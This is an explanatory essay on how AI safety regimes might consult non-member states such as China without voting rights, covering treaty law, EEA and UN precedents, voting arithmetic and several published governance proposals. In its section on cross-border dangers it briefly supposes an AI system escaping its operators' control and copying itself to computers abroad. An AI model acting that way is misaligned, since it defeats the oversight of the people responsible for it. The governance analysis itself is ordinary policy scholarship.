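# How AI safety regimes can consult non-member states without giving them a vote

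## Members, outsiders and decision rights

An AI safety regime is the set of rules, bodies and habits through which a group of states manages the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Such a regime seldom includes every state that builds advanced AI, so its members must decide how to deal with those outside. They may leave an outside state alone, or admit it and give it a vote. They may also consult it, which means telling it what they plan to do, hearing its response, and then deciding among themselves.

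In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI models, met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on how to run such tests. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although its companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The guidance is not binding, but the members use it to agree on what counts as a proper test, and China has no seat in those discussions. Likewise, the United States is not a member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded.

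### Why an outsider's conduct matters

Members cannot ignore how outsiders behave, because the most serious dangers of frontier AI cross borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals for agreements between states and sorts the dangers into malicious use and malfunction. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The worst malfunction is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

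With only a network connection, an attacker can use a model that is good at finding software flaws against a hospital or power company abroad. Travellers can carry a disease engineered with a model's help to other countries. A system that has slipped out of its operators' control could copy itself to computers abroad. Governments cannot simply forbid the abilities behind these dangers, because some also have beneficial uses. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins fold, which helps chemists find new drugs but could also help someone develop a bioweapon.

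Competition adds to the problem. If a rival skips safety tests, companies inside the regime can complain that testing slows them down, and their governments have a reason to relax the rules. Scholefield and colleagues list this pressure among the main grounds for international agreements, along with the global supply chain for AI hardware, which means that checking compliance will probably take several countries' help. But a regime has less reason to seek a rival's cooperation on bias, false content and intrusions on privacy, which Kerry and colleagues expect governments to deal with largely at home.

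### Safety institutes and compute

Rules on dangerous models require someone to test the models and some way of picking out which ones to test.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Names vary by country, and include Britain's AI Security Institute and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Much of the work concerns testing methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same three sets of questions. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how their experts met weekly and recorded each choice of setting, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. A later joint exercise on AI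 agents, which plan a course of action and use tools, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Rewording a test question can shift a model's score considerably, and the British institute has stated that testing cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. So for the most part, an institute measures and advises. Scholefield and colleagues would go further and let an international network of institutes pause the development of a model whose risks are unacceptable. The states in that network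 would then hold real power over each other's companies, and membership would matter far more than it does now.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so lawmakers use the count as a first filter. The EU's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a class with "systemic risk". A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded the European threshold but not the American one.

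Proposals for international treaties mostly set lower compute thresholds. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Any fixed threshold goes out of date, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. One proposal would therefore require the treaty's parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Some researchers distrust compute as a measure because its link to capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. Others disagree about whether to count only the compute used for initial training or to include later improvement and use. A state whose companies train large models has an interest in these choices, whether or not it belongs to the regime that makes them.

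### The terms

Suppose a group of states adopts a rule that developers must let an institute test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release, to see whether it can help with biological weapons. The regime consists of the rule, the institutes that run the tests, and the meetings at which officials revise the compute threshold. A member is a state that takes part in the regime's decisions and is bound by them. A non-member state, or outsider, has no part in the decisions, even if it sends people to the meetings.

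A decision right is a formal power to adopt, block or amend the regime's decisions. It is usually a vote. When members decide by consensus, each one also has a decision right, because it can block a measure by withholding its agreement.

Consultation is a procedure that lets an outsider learn of a proposal and respond before the members decide. If the members lower the training-compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and brief the outsider the following week, they have only informed it. A general exchange of views, such as the US-China dialogue on AI, counts as consultation only if one side brings a proposal it has not yet settled. The *Agreement on the European Economic Area* (EEA), which ties Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to the EU's single market, contains a developed version of the procedure. Under Article 99, the European Commission seeks advice from those countries' experts while drafting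 a law, just as it does from EU experts. It sends the three countries a copy of the proposal when it sends the proposal to the EU's Council, and either side can then ask for talks before the Council decides.

An undertaking is an outsider's promise to follow some of the regime's rules without joining. In the example, the outsider might promise to run the biological test on its own largest models and share the results. Verification means checking, by measurement, records or inspection, that a state does what it has promised. Here, inspectors might ask to see the test logs.

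### Presence, voice, obligation and decision

A state can have a right to attend a regime's meetings, a right to speak at them, an obligation to follow the regime's rules, and a share in deciding those rules. A full member normally has all four, but a state can have any of the first three without the fourth.

The European AI Board consists of representatives of the EU's member states and advises on carrying out the AI Act, as the European Commission explains. In June 2026 the Board's chair announced that Moldova had become an observer, according to Digital Watch in *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. Moldovan officials can now follow the Board's work by attending its meetings, but only EU member states are members. Ukraine attended its first meeting as an observer in October 2025, and its Ministry of Digital Transformation says in *Ukraine joins the European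 AI Board* (2025) that the status lets the country take part in discussions. Because the word "observer" doesn't define how much a state may say, a regime has to put that in writing.

The United Nations Security Council lets some states join its discussions without giving them a vote. Under Article 31 of the UN Charter, a UN member without a seat on the Council may take part "without vote" when the Council considers that the matter specially affects that member's interests. The Council has no such discretion over a state that is party to a dispute before it. Article 32, as reproduced in The Procedure of the UN Security Council, requires the Council to invite that state to the discussion, again without a vote, even if the state is not a UN member.

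Norway takes part in the single market on condition that EU laws affecting that market continuously enter the EEA Agreement, as the Norwegian Government explains in *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*. Norway has no vote in the EU on what those laws say. It sits on the joint committee that brings each law into the agreement, so its consent is still needed, but by then the EU has already settled the text. The European Free Trade Association, to which Norway belongs, acknowledges in *Decision shaping* that its states have "little influence" on the EU's decision-making phase and urges them to be active before that phase begins.

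The Norwegian law firm BAHR reports in *The EU AI Act* that the AI Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement and that the Norwegian government hopes to put a bill before parliament in spring 2027. For now, therefore, Norway attends the AI Board as an observer and is not bound by the act that the Board helps to carry out. Once the act enters the agreement, Norway will be bound by it but will still have no vote in the EU.

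A regime can also offer consultation in exchange for compliance. *Third State participation in EU agencies*, an article in *Common Market Law Review*, describes the non-voting seats that Norway and its partners hold in EU agencies as something the EU offers to outside countries willing to be bound by the agencies' decisions. A rival power is unlikely to accept such broad terms, but it might promise to follow a single rule in exchange for a hearing on it.

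If the members can hear a state's objection, reject it and adopt the measure anyway, the state has a voice but no decision right. A country with a large AI industry may still persuade members to change their minds, and no procedure can or should prevent that influence.

### What treaty law requires

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that is not a party to the treaty) without its consent. The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that prepared the drafts for the convention, based this rule on the sovereignty and independence of states in the commentary to its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*. Its members all agreed that a treaty alone never creates an obligation for a third state, but they disagreed about whether it could give such a state a right.

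Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state outside a treaty can take on an obligation from it if the parties intend the provision to create that obligation and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. The International Law Commission regards this as a second agreement, alongside the treaty, between the parties and the outside state.

When a non-member accepts part of a treaty, its obligations depend on the wording of its acceptance, as a dispute between France and Switzerland shows. Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles described the old arrangements for free zones on the French side of the border near Geneva as out of date. Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, conditionally acquiesced in the article in a note of May 1919, but made clear that it was not agreeing to the end of the zones. France later argued before the Permanent Court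 of International Justice that Article 435 had abolished them. The Court rejected the argument because the article bound Switzerland only as far as its note had accepted it. By the same reasoning, an outsider that accepts part of an AI safety treaty owes only what its acceptance says, so members who want a firm undertaking should put as much care into that document as into the treaty.

Rights are easier to confer than obligations. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties must intend to give the non-member state a right, but its assent is presumed unless there is a sign to the contrary. A treaty could therefore entitle a non-member to receive proposals and comment on them. The International Law Commission distinguished such a right from a mere benefit, and the difference depends on what the parties intended. A clause under which members "will share drafts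 where appropriate" looks more like a benefit. The non-member must comply with any conditions attached to the right, which could include keeping the drafts confidential.

Members could give away more than they intend under Article 37, which governs later changes. Once an outsider has accepted an obligation, the parties can revoke or modify it only with the outsider's consent, unless both sides have agreed otherwise. Suppose the outsider has promised to test models above 10^26 operations and the members then lower their own threshold to 10^25. The outsider cannot stop them, but its own threshold stays at 10^26 until it agrees to a change. A clause in the original undertaking could provide for automatic updates, if the outsider accepts it. The default for rights favours the members, who can withdraw an outsider's right to be consulted unless it is established that they meant the right to be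 irrevocable without the outsider's consent.

The states that have joined a treaty decide whether to change it. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 40 entitles each contracting state to receive notice of a proposed amendment and to take part in the decision on it. Third states have no such entitlement. Article 38 also leaves open the possibility that a treaty's rule will come to bind third states as customary international law, which grows out of the general practice of states.

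### Membership without a treaty

Most international AI bodies have no treaty behind them, so these rules apply to them only by analogy. Negotiating and ratifying a convention is slow, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that governments would at first rely on nonbinding agreements and declarations of principle. Kerry and colleagues' survey a year later largely supports this prediction. The efforts it covers are mostly principles, voluntary codes and networks, and the only binding agreement between states is the Council of Europe's framework convention. Companies and civil society groups take part in many of these efforts, but governments keep the decisive role in setting agendas and negotiating texts, as Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

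A state belongs to a body of this kind largely because the other members invite it and treat it as a member. The rules bind it politically, and ignoring them damages its reputation. Members can also change such a body quickly. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network of testing institutes confirmed a new name and a narrower focus on the science of measurement, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

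This informality makes it easier to include outsiders, since members can invite Chinese scientists to a workshop without amending a treaty, but it also makes decision rights harder to see. Where a body has no voting rules, those who draft the text and those who must approve it before publication hold the power to decide. An outsider that joins the drafting group and gets used to approving each version may in time gain something close to a veto without members ever voting to grant one. Members can guard against this by recording, before the first meeting, which states must agree to a text and which may only comment on it.

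## Whether to exclude, consult or admit a rival state

Members have to decide whether to exclude, consult or admit a rival state before they can record which states must agree to a text and which may only comment. Published proposals range from cutting an uncooperative China off from AI-related trade to having it lead the regime jointly with the United States. Much of the disagreement is about what the regime is for. States that want to stay ahead of China in AI have little reason to give it a vote, but those that want to halt the most dangerous development everywhere need China to take part.

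### Coalitions that start without China

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a global coalition of democracies. Its members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their rules for testing models, and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. The coalition would start with democracies that already share its aims, then admit less naturally aligned countries willing to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits, and ideally grow to include the whole world.

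Some of those standards are political. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, so China could run every safety test the coalition uses and still not qualify. Amodei gives no voting rule, but each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which suggests that members would act by agreement among governments. The essay contains no procedure for consulting states outside the coalition.

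The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the terms for outsiders in much more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. Under his proposal, several governments would own and oversee a single project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval.

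The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve another 10% for countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies that invested would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

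MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse. He also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely.

Under the draft treaty, a country that does not join is in good standing if it meets two conditions. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 operations without the project's permission, and it must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it would receive:

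- a fraction of the project's profits, through the 10% of equity, half of which the project divides equally among countries and half by population
- the ability to buy access to models that the project has opened to outside users, and to trade for new products developed by AI
- a commitment that AI will not be used to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil
- a commitment to a fair share of newly valuable resources.

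A country that is not in good standing gets none of this, and members cut it out of any AI-related trade. Members use the rule for major decisions to decide which countries are in good standing. The draft lists influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips only as benefits of membership, so a non-member's equity would apparently pay a dividend without carrying a vote.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes several bodies that would work together. The broadest is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material and inspects nuclear sites. Belfield sees a case for including China, since states in the same forum are less likely to undercut one another on safety. But he expects the agency to be made up of US allies, because hostility between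 the US and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fear of Chinese espionage are obstacles to wider membership.

Alongside the agency, the United States would lead a partnership of allies and companies to train frontier models. Belfield would exclude a rival state from this partnership entirely because of the risk of theft, but would give the rival ways to check that the project does not threaten it.

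The allies in this partnership would probably not vote either. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, and concludes that all risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. The allies could still object or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Because they supply chips, researchers and energy, Washington would have to take a threat to leave seriously. A rival that members consult from outside can object but has no membership to withdraw, so it needs another source of bargaining power.

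### Proposals that give China a seat

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in May 2026 that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He spoke hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. The body could resemble the IAEA, to which China belongs, and governments could build it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' safety institutes. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

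Lehane's idea leaves open what American leadership would mean when members disagree. The IAEA's General Conference gives each state one vote, as Belfield notes, and decides by simple majority. If the new body copied those rules, China and the United States would each have one vote, and either could be outvoted.

The plan that gives China the most prominent place would stop AI development at the frontier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that states prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They believe that using present methods to build superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would be the first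 members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could later admit some of them, but it would start small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change.

Scher and colleagues base their case for including China on how quickly others could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under the plan, that inspections could expose sensitive information, and that neither government is now worried enough to sign.

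Under this design, China would share control, while American allies such as Britain and Japan could at first be parties without a seat on the council. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips.

### China's case for equal participation

The Chinese government argues that every country should take part in making the rules for AI, with the United Nations central to the process. In its June 2026 white paper on global governance, it urges all countries to uphold an international system with the UN at its core "instead of reinventing the wheel". Orange Wang, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, noted that the paper supports changing the existing system but not replacing it. On this view, a coalition of democracies is a new, narrower authority that claims the right to write rules for a technology everyone will use.

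In his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi called for "true multilateralism" and a "consensus-based global governance framework" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also asked countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. American limits on chip exports are an obvious example of what China objects to. Yet he also called for early warning and emergency response systems, measures against malicious use, and AI that always stays under human control, most of which a Western safety institute could endorse.

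The Chinese argument has support outside China. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China has also built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement that creates it. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter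 and a vision of "extensive consultation".

The agreement's text is a better guide to how China treats equality in practice. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that membership is open to all states and that the agreement sets no criteria for it, although the organisation's Council must approve each application. The Council first seeks consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. At least two-thirds of the membership must attend, so with the 29 original signatories as members the minimum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.)

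The United States could apply for a seat on these terms. It would have one vote among 30 or more in an organisation whose purposes include an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI. American officials might expect the other members to invoke that phrase against chip controls and win the vote. That would be a reason to stay out, similar to those that Western proposals give for denying China a vote.

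### Blocking

Existing members have the most to fear from a new member's vote when that vote can block action. Suppose a hypothetical body of ten states decides by consensus, and each state independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given proposal. The chance that all ten accept is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the body admits a rival that accepts half of all proposals, the chance of passing falls to 0.95^10 × 0.5, or about 30%. Consulting the rival without admitting it would leave the chance at about 60%, unless the rival changed some members' minds.

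Under consensus, four proposals in ten fail even before the rival joins, although each member accepts 95% of them. Consensus becomes harder to reach as a body grows, even among friendly states. By the same arithmetic, a council of two, in which one state accepts 95% of proposals and the other accepts half, would pass about 48%. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues, who need China as a member, want so few other members.

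Allied governments read the same evidence, talk before meetings and often take the same position, so treating their votes as independent understates how often they would agree. If the ten members always took the same position, they would pass 95% of proposals, far more than if they voted independently. Adding an independent rival would still halve the total, to about 48%.

A rival's objections may also depend on what the members want. Suppose the members still agree on 60% of proposals and the rival still accepts half. If the members also agree on everything the rival accepts, 50% of proposals pass. If the rival's objections are all to proposals the members agree on, only 10% pass. The pass rate is probably closer to 10% for measures that would slow the rival's own companies, but it may be closer to 50% for measures against a shared danger, such as terrorists using a model to make a pathogen.

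The calculation also treats proposals as fixed, whereas diplomats rewrite a text until the most reluctant state can accept it. A body that admits a rival might therefore adopt as many measures as before, but weaker ones. A state that can block measures can also demand concessions in return for its consent, for instance by holding up a testing standard until members relax a trade restriction.

A different voting rule gives a very different result. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* separates the choice of how to distribute votes from the choice of how many votes a decision needs. The table keeps one vote per state and the earlier probabilities, and changes only the number of votes needed.

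| Rule | Ten members | Ten members and the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 60% | 30% |
| Two-thirds majority | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Simple majority | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under either majority rule, the rival can hardly stop a measure that most members want. Its vote matters more when the members are divided. If each of the ten members accepts a contested proposal with probability 0.6, they split five to five about one time in five, and the rival's vote would decide the outcome under a simple majority.

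The risk that a rival will block decisions is therefore a strong reason to keep it out of a consensus body, but a much weaker reason to deny it one vote among many. Under majority rule, however, existing members must accept that they too can lose votes, and Belfield doubts that the United States would agree to that for frontier AI. A powerful state that loses a vote on its own security may also ignore the result, and a regime with few means of enforcement could do little about it.

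Weighted votes protect the strongest member from that outcome. In MacAskill's project, China could buy the whole 23% of equity open to later investors and still lack the third of the votes needed to block a major decision alone. It would also have no part in the founders' separate approval. The United States, with 52%, could block anything. These weights prevent China from blocking major decisions alone, but they leave it so little influence that its only reasons to join would be the profits and the chips.

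### Leaks and diverging values

The fear of leaks is most justified where a regime builds AI. Belfield's partnership and MacAskill's project would both hold the weights of the world's most capable models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, so a thief who copied them would have the model. A regime whose members only agree on test methods holds much less worth stealing. Its most sensitive material would be the tests and the weaknesses they reveal.

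Having a vote is also separate from having access to secrets. MacAskill would encrypt the project's weights and divide the parts among the founders, so that even a founder with a vote could not use them alone. A state without a vote can still learn a great deal from a careless briefing. Belfield points out that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, so excluding rivals does not remove the risk of espionage.

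Still, if the regime decides whether particular models are too dangerous to release, giving a rival a vote means either showing it sensitive results or having it vote without the evidence it needs to vote responsibly. Consultation avoids this problem because members can choose what to show the rival, though the rival will know they have selected the evidence and may discount it.

Differences in values give members a reason to withhold some votes from a rival state, but perhaps not all of them. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because he expects them to reflect and compromise more than authoritarian governments, and partly because each would insist on checks against the others. That argument matters most when members decide whom an AI system should obey and what values it should follow, which his draft treats as major decisions. Amodei similarly worries that AI could make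 repression far more effective, and a state that practises repression should not help write the limits on it.

Neither argument bears much on whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A government can censor its citizens and still not want terrorists to have a pathogen. A regime limited to such dangers therefore has less reason to exclude a rival over its values than one that also covers surveillance, political speech or military use. Technical questions can still become political, because a compute threshold may affect one country's companies but not another's.

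### The legitimacy objection

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) replied to Amodei within weeks on behalf of those left out. Ryan agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models but thinks a closed group cannot manage a global danger. Such a group would struggle to verify what happens where the risk lies, because its inspectors would work mainly in countries its members already trust. It would also lack legitimacy, because Ryan thinks those expected to follow the rules must have had some part in shaping them.

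Ryan takes the nuclear age as his model. It produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards, which were designed for rivals as well as friends. He points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed. Ryan would begin a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI and give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He would give a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

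Amodei's essay contains part of an answer, since the coalition is meant to grow and any state that meets its standards could join. But a state that joins later accepts standards that others wrote, which is what Ryan objects to. MacAskill is more candid in a note that appeared some months before Ryan's article. He calls his proposed small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to gain some international control over AGI, the alternative he has in mind being a single country making all the decisions. How far this answers Ryan depends on whether a broader body is feasible, and the White House's hostility to worldwide governance suggests that for now it may not be.

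Broad membership does not guarantee verification. Ryan recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, ending a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early. The nuclear record is also mixed. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The treaty also allows some members to have nuclear weapons but not others, a division that Belfield reports has been criticized as unfair.

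Inspectors need a state's permission to enter, and a state can give it without having a vote in the regime that sends them. Belfield cites the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. But the two countries had negotiated those treaties as equals. A rival that could only comment on a regime's rules may refuse to open its data centres, or demand to inspect the members' in return.

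The strength of the legitimacy objection also depends on what the regime does to outsiders. If members only agree on how to test their own companies' models, they impose nothing on China. MacAskill's project is harder to defend on this ground. It would forbid non-members to train models above a certain size, judge whether they had complied, and exclude violators from AI-related trade. A country could therefore lose that trade for crossing a threshold it had no vote on.

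Admitting China would still leave open how to treat other states. A council of two great powers might verify a great deal and still give Togo or Brazil no part in making the rules. Ryan's argument supports giving a vote to the state best able to cause AI's dangers, but it supports giving a voice to the states most exposed to those dangers at least as strongly.

### Between exclusion and admission

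None of these five plans provides for consulting a rival before members decide. Amodei would exclude the rival until it qualifies, and MacAskill would pay it to comply. Lehane would admit it, as would Scher and colleagues. Belfield comes closest to consultation and suggests that the allied partnership could reassure a rival by sharing redacted versions of its own risk assessments and test results, but the plan doesn't commit the partnership to considering the rival's response.

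Ryan's standard for legitimacy is that those who must comply have had "some part" in shaping the rules. Consultation can meet that standard if, for example, a rival persuades members to correct a flawed test. But if the rival submits comments year after year and nothing changes, it and other outsiders would be right to say that it has had no part in shaping the rules. Consultation would also not satisfy Ryan's demand that a broader body hold the power to restrict dangerous systems.

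For members, the obvious drawbacks of consultation are delay and the risk of revealing too much. Those who think as Amodei does might add that it weakens the incentive to join, since a state that is consulted without meeting the coalition's standards has less reason to meet them. They may also fear that regular meetings lend respectability to a government whose use of AI they condemn. But if members exclude the rival, they will write rules for a shared danger without hearing from engineers who build some of the most capable models.

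A rival that accepts a seat without a vote gives up more in status than in practice. It can still reject the rules, and it learns what members are planning. But China would be accepting a lower rank in a field where it insists on equality, and members could cite its presence as evidence that their rules have wide support. Its comments might also reveal which limits would hurt its companies most.

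The United States would face the same choice if WAICO offered it a hearing. American experts could point out errors in a draft standard before dozens of countries adopted it, but taking part would help establish the Chinese-founded organisation as a place where such standards are made.

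## How a forum can consult an outsider and leave decisions with members

A regime can use some or all of seven steps to consult an outsider without giving it a vote. Members give notice of a proposal, let the outsider see the papers, take its written comments, seat its experts in working groups and reply to its objections. They then decide among themselves and publish the result.

### The seven steps

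An outsider's engineers can try out a draft test on their own models and report what went wrong if they have six weeks' notice, but with two days they can do little more than complain. The *Agreement on the European Economic Area* requires the European Commission to seek outside experts' advice while it is still drafting. A regime could instead wait until it has a finished draft. With early notice, a rival's companies could rush to finish a large training run before the rule exists, or its diplomats could lobby the members most likely to waver. Members also need an exception for emergencies, so that they can act first and explain afterwards. They should define it narrowly, or they may use it whenever consultation is inconvenient.

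An outsider needs to read the papers to say anything useful, because it cannot find an error in a scoring rule from a summary. But the full draft of a test may include the questions, and a company that trains its model on them makes the results meaningless. Canada's safety institute recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method clearly but withhold details such as datasets on weapons or hacking, which AISI calls "selective disclosure". Members could also let the outsider's experts read some papers in a supervised room without taking copies. Members should say when they have withheld something, so that the outsider knows which parts of the draft it could not check.

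Written comments put the outsider's objections on record. Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, sent the EU detailed comments on a package of electricity grid laws. He objected to a plan to reserve some of the income from congested power lines for projects on an EU list, and proposed deleting the article containing it. Members can answer comments that specific. Long or repeated comments can delay decisions, so the process needs a deadline and perhaps a page limit.

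A forum can also invite comments from everyone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, released its draft practices for automated testing for public comment (NIST, 2026). An open call avoids arguments about a rival's status, but it gives the rival's comments no more standing than anyone else's.

A seat in an expert group usually gives an outsider more influence than a letter, because the outsider's experts can suggest changes before governments have committed themselves to a text. It also lets the outsider see where members disagree and what they do not yet know how to test. Members can reveal less by admitting the outsider to a single project rather than a permanent group, inviting scientists instead of officials, or closing part of each meeting. A formal right to attend may also give an outsider less influence than it appears to. AALEP's *EFTA-3*,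 an undated page from an association of Brussels lobbyists, describes committee chairs who do not welcome experts from Norway and its partners, and experts who hold back their views in deference to EU states. This is weak evidence, but an AI safety regime could easily have the same problem if it admitted a rival whose presence many members resent.

A reasoned reply shows the outsider that somebody has considered its comments, and it makes members find a reason for each comment they reject. Those reasons may reveal gaps in the members' knowledge or prompt the outsider to argue, so members should limit the exchange to one round. A short reply could list each comment as accepted, partly accepted or rejected, with a sentence of explanation and a confidential annex where necessary. Members can also answer in a meeting, which is faster but leaves no public record.

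Only members take part in the decision. The outsider could stay and listen, but it would then see how each state voted and could put pressure on those that voted against it. If it leaves, it needs some assurance that the voters have seen its objections. When certain measures go to the EU's Council, Article 100 of the Agreement on the European Economic Area requires the Commission to pass on the outside experts' views. An AI safety regime could similarly attach the outsider's comments to the voting papers.

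Publishing the finished standard lets the outsider see whether its comments changed anything, and lets its laboratories use the standard without joining the regime. Members could publish the standard alone or include the comments and replies. Including them makes a good objection harder to ignore, but gives the outsider a platform for a public complaint. Either way, the published text should say that members consulted the outsider, and should not imply that the outsider agreed.

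### Three tiers for the network of safety institutes

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed sorting states and organisations into three tiers with different rights. They wrote shortly before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. At the time, the network had ten members and no formal procedures for admitting new ones or making decisions.

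| | Core member | Associate member | Observer member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent national body | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | Other countries, international organisations, academic institutions and companies with relevant expertise |
| Part in decisions | Full voting rights | Can follow decision-making and join in some of it, without a vote | No formal part |
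| Working groups | Lead them | Take part in them | Take part in specific groups or projects |
| Shared resources | All | Some | Some |
| Duties | Take part in all activities, lead working groups and help to run the network, for instance by hosting meetings | Contribute actively to working groups and share relevant information | Give expert advice, join project groups and support public engagement |

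Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, because they could see everything the network shares. Adan and colleagues warn that the network could become unwieldy unless core members set criteria for observers.

One proposal is to admit the Chinese state as an associate. China is not new to AI, but the associate tier could also include countries that core members hesitate to work with for security or geopolitical reasons. China could then join discussions of shared dangers without core members having to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. Britain did something similar at its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

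Alternatively, members could leave the Chinese government out and admit particular institutions or scientists as observers. Adan and colleagues name several candidates:

- individual experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan
- the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, whose leaders have repeatedly voiced concern about extreme risks from AI
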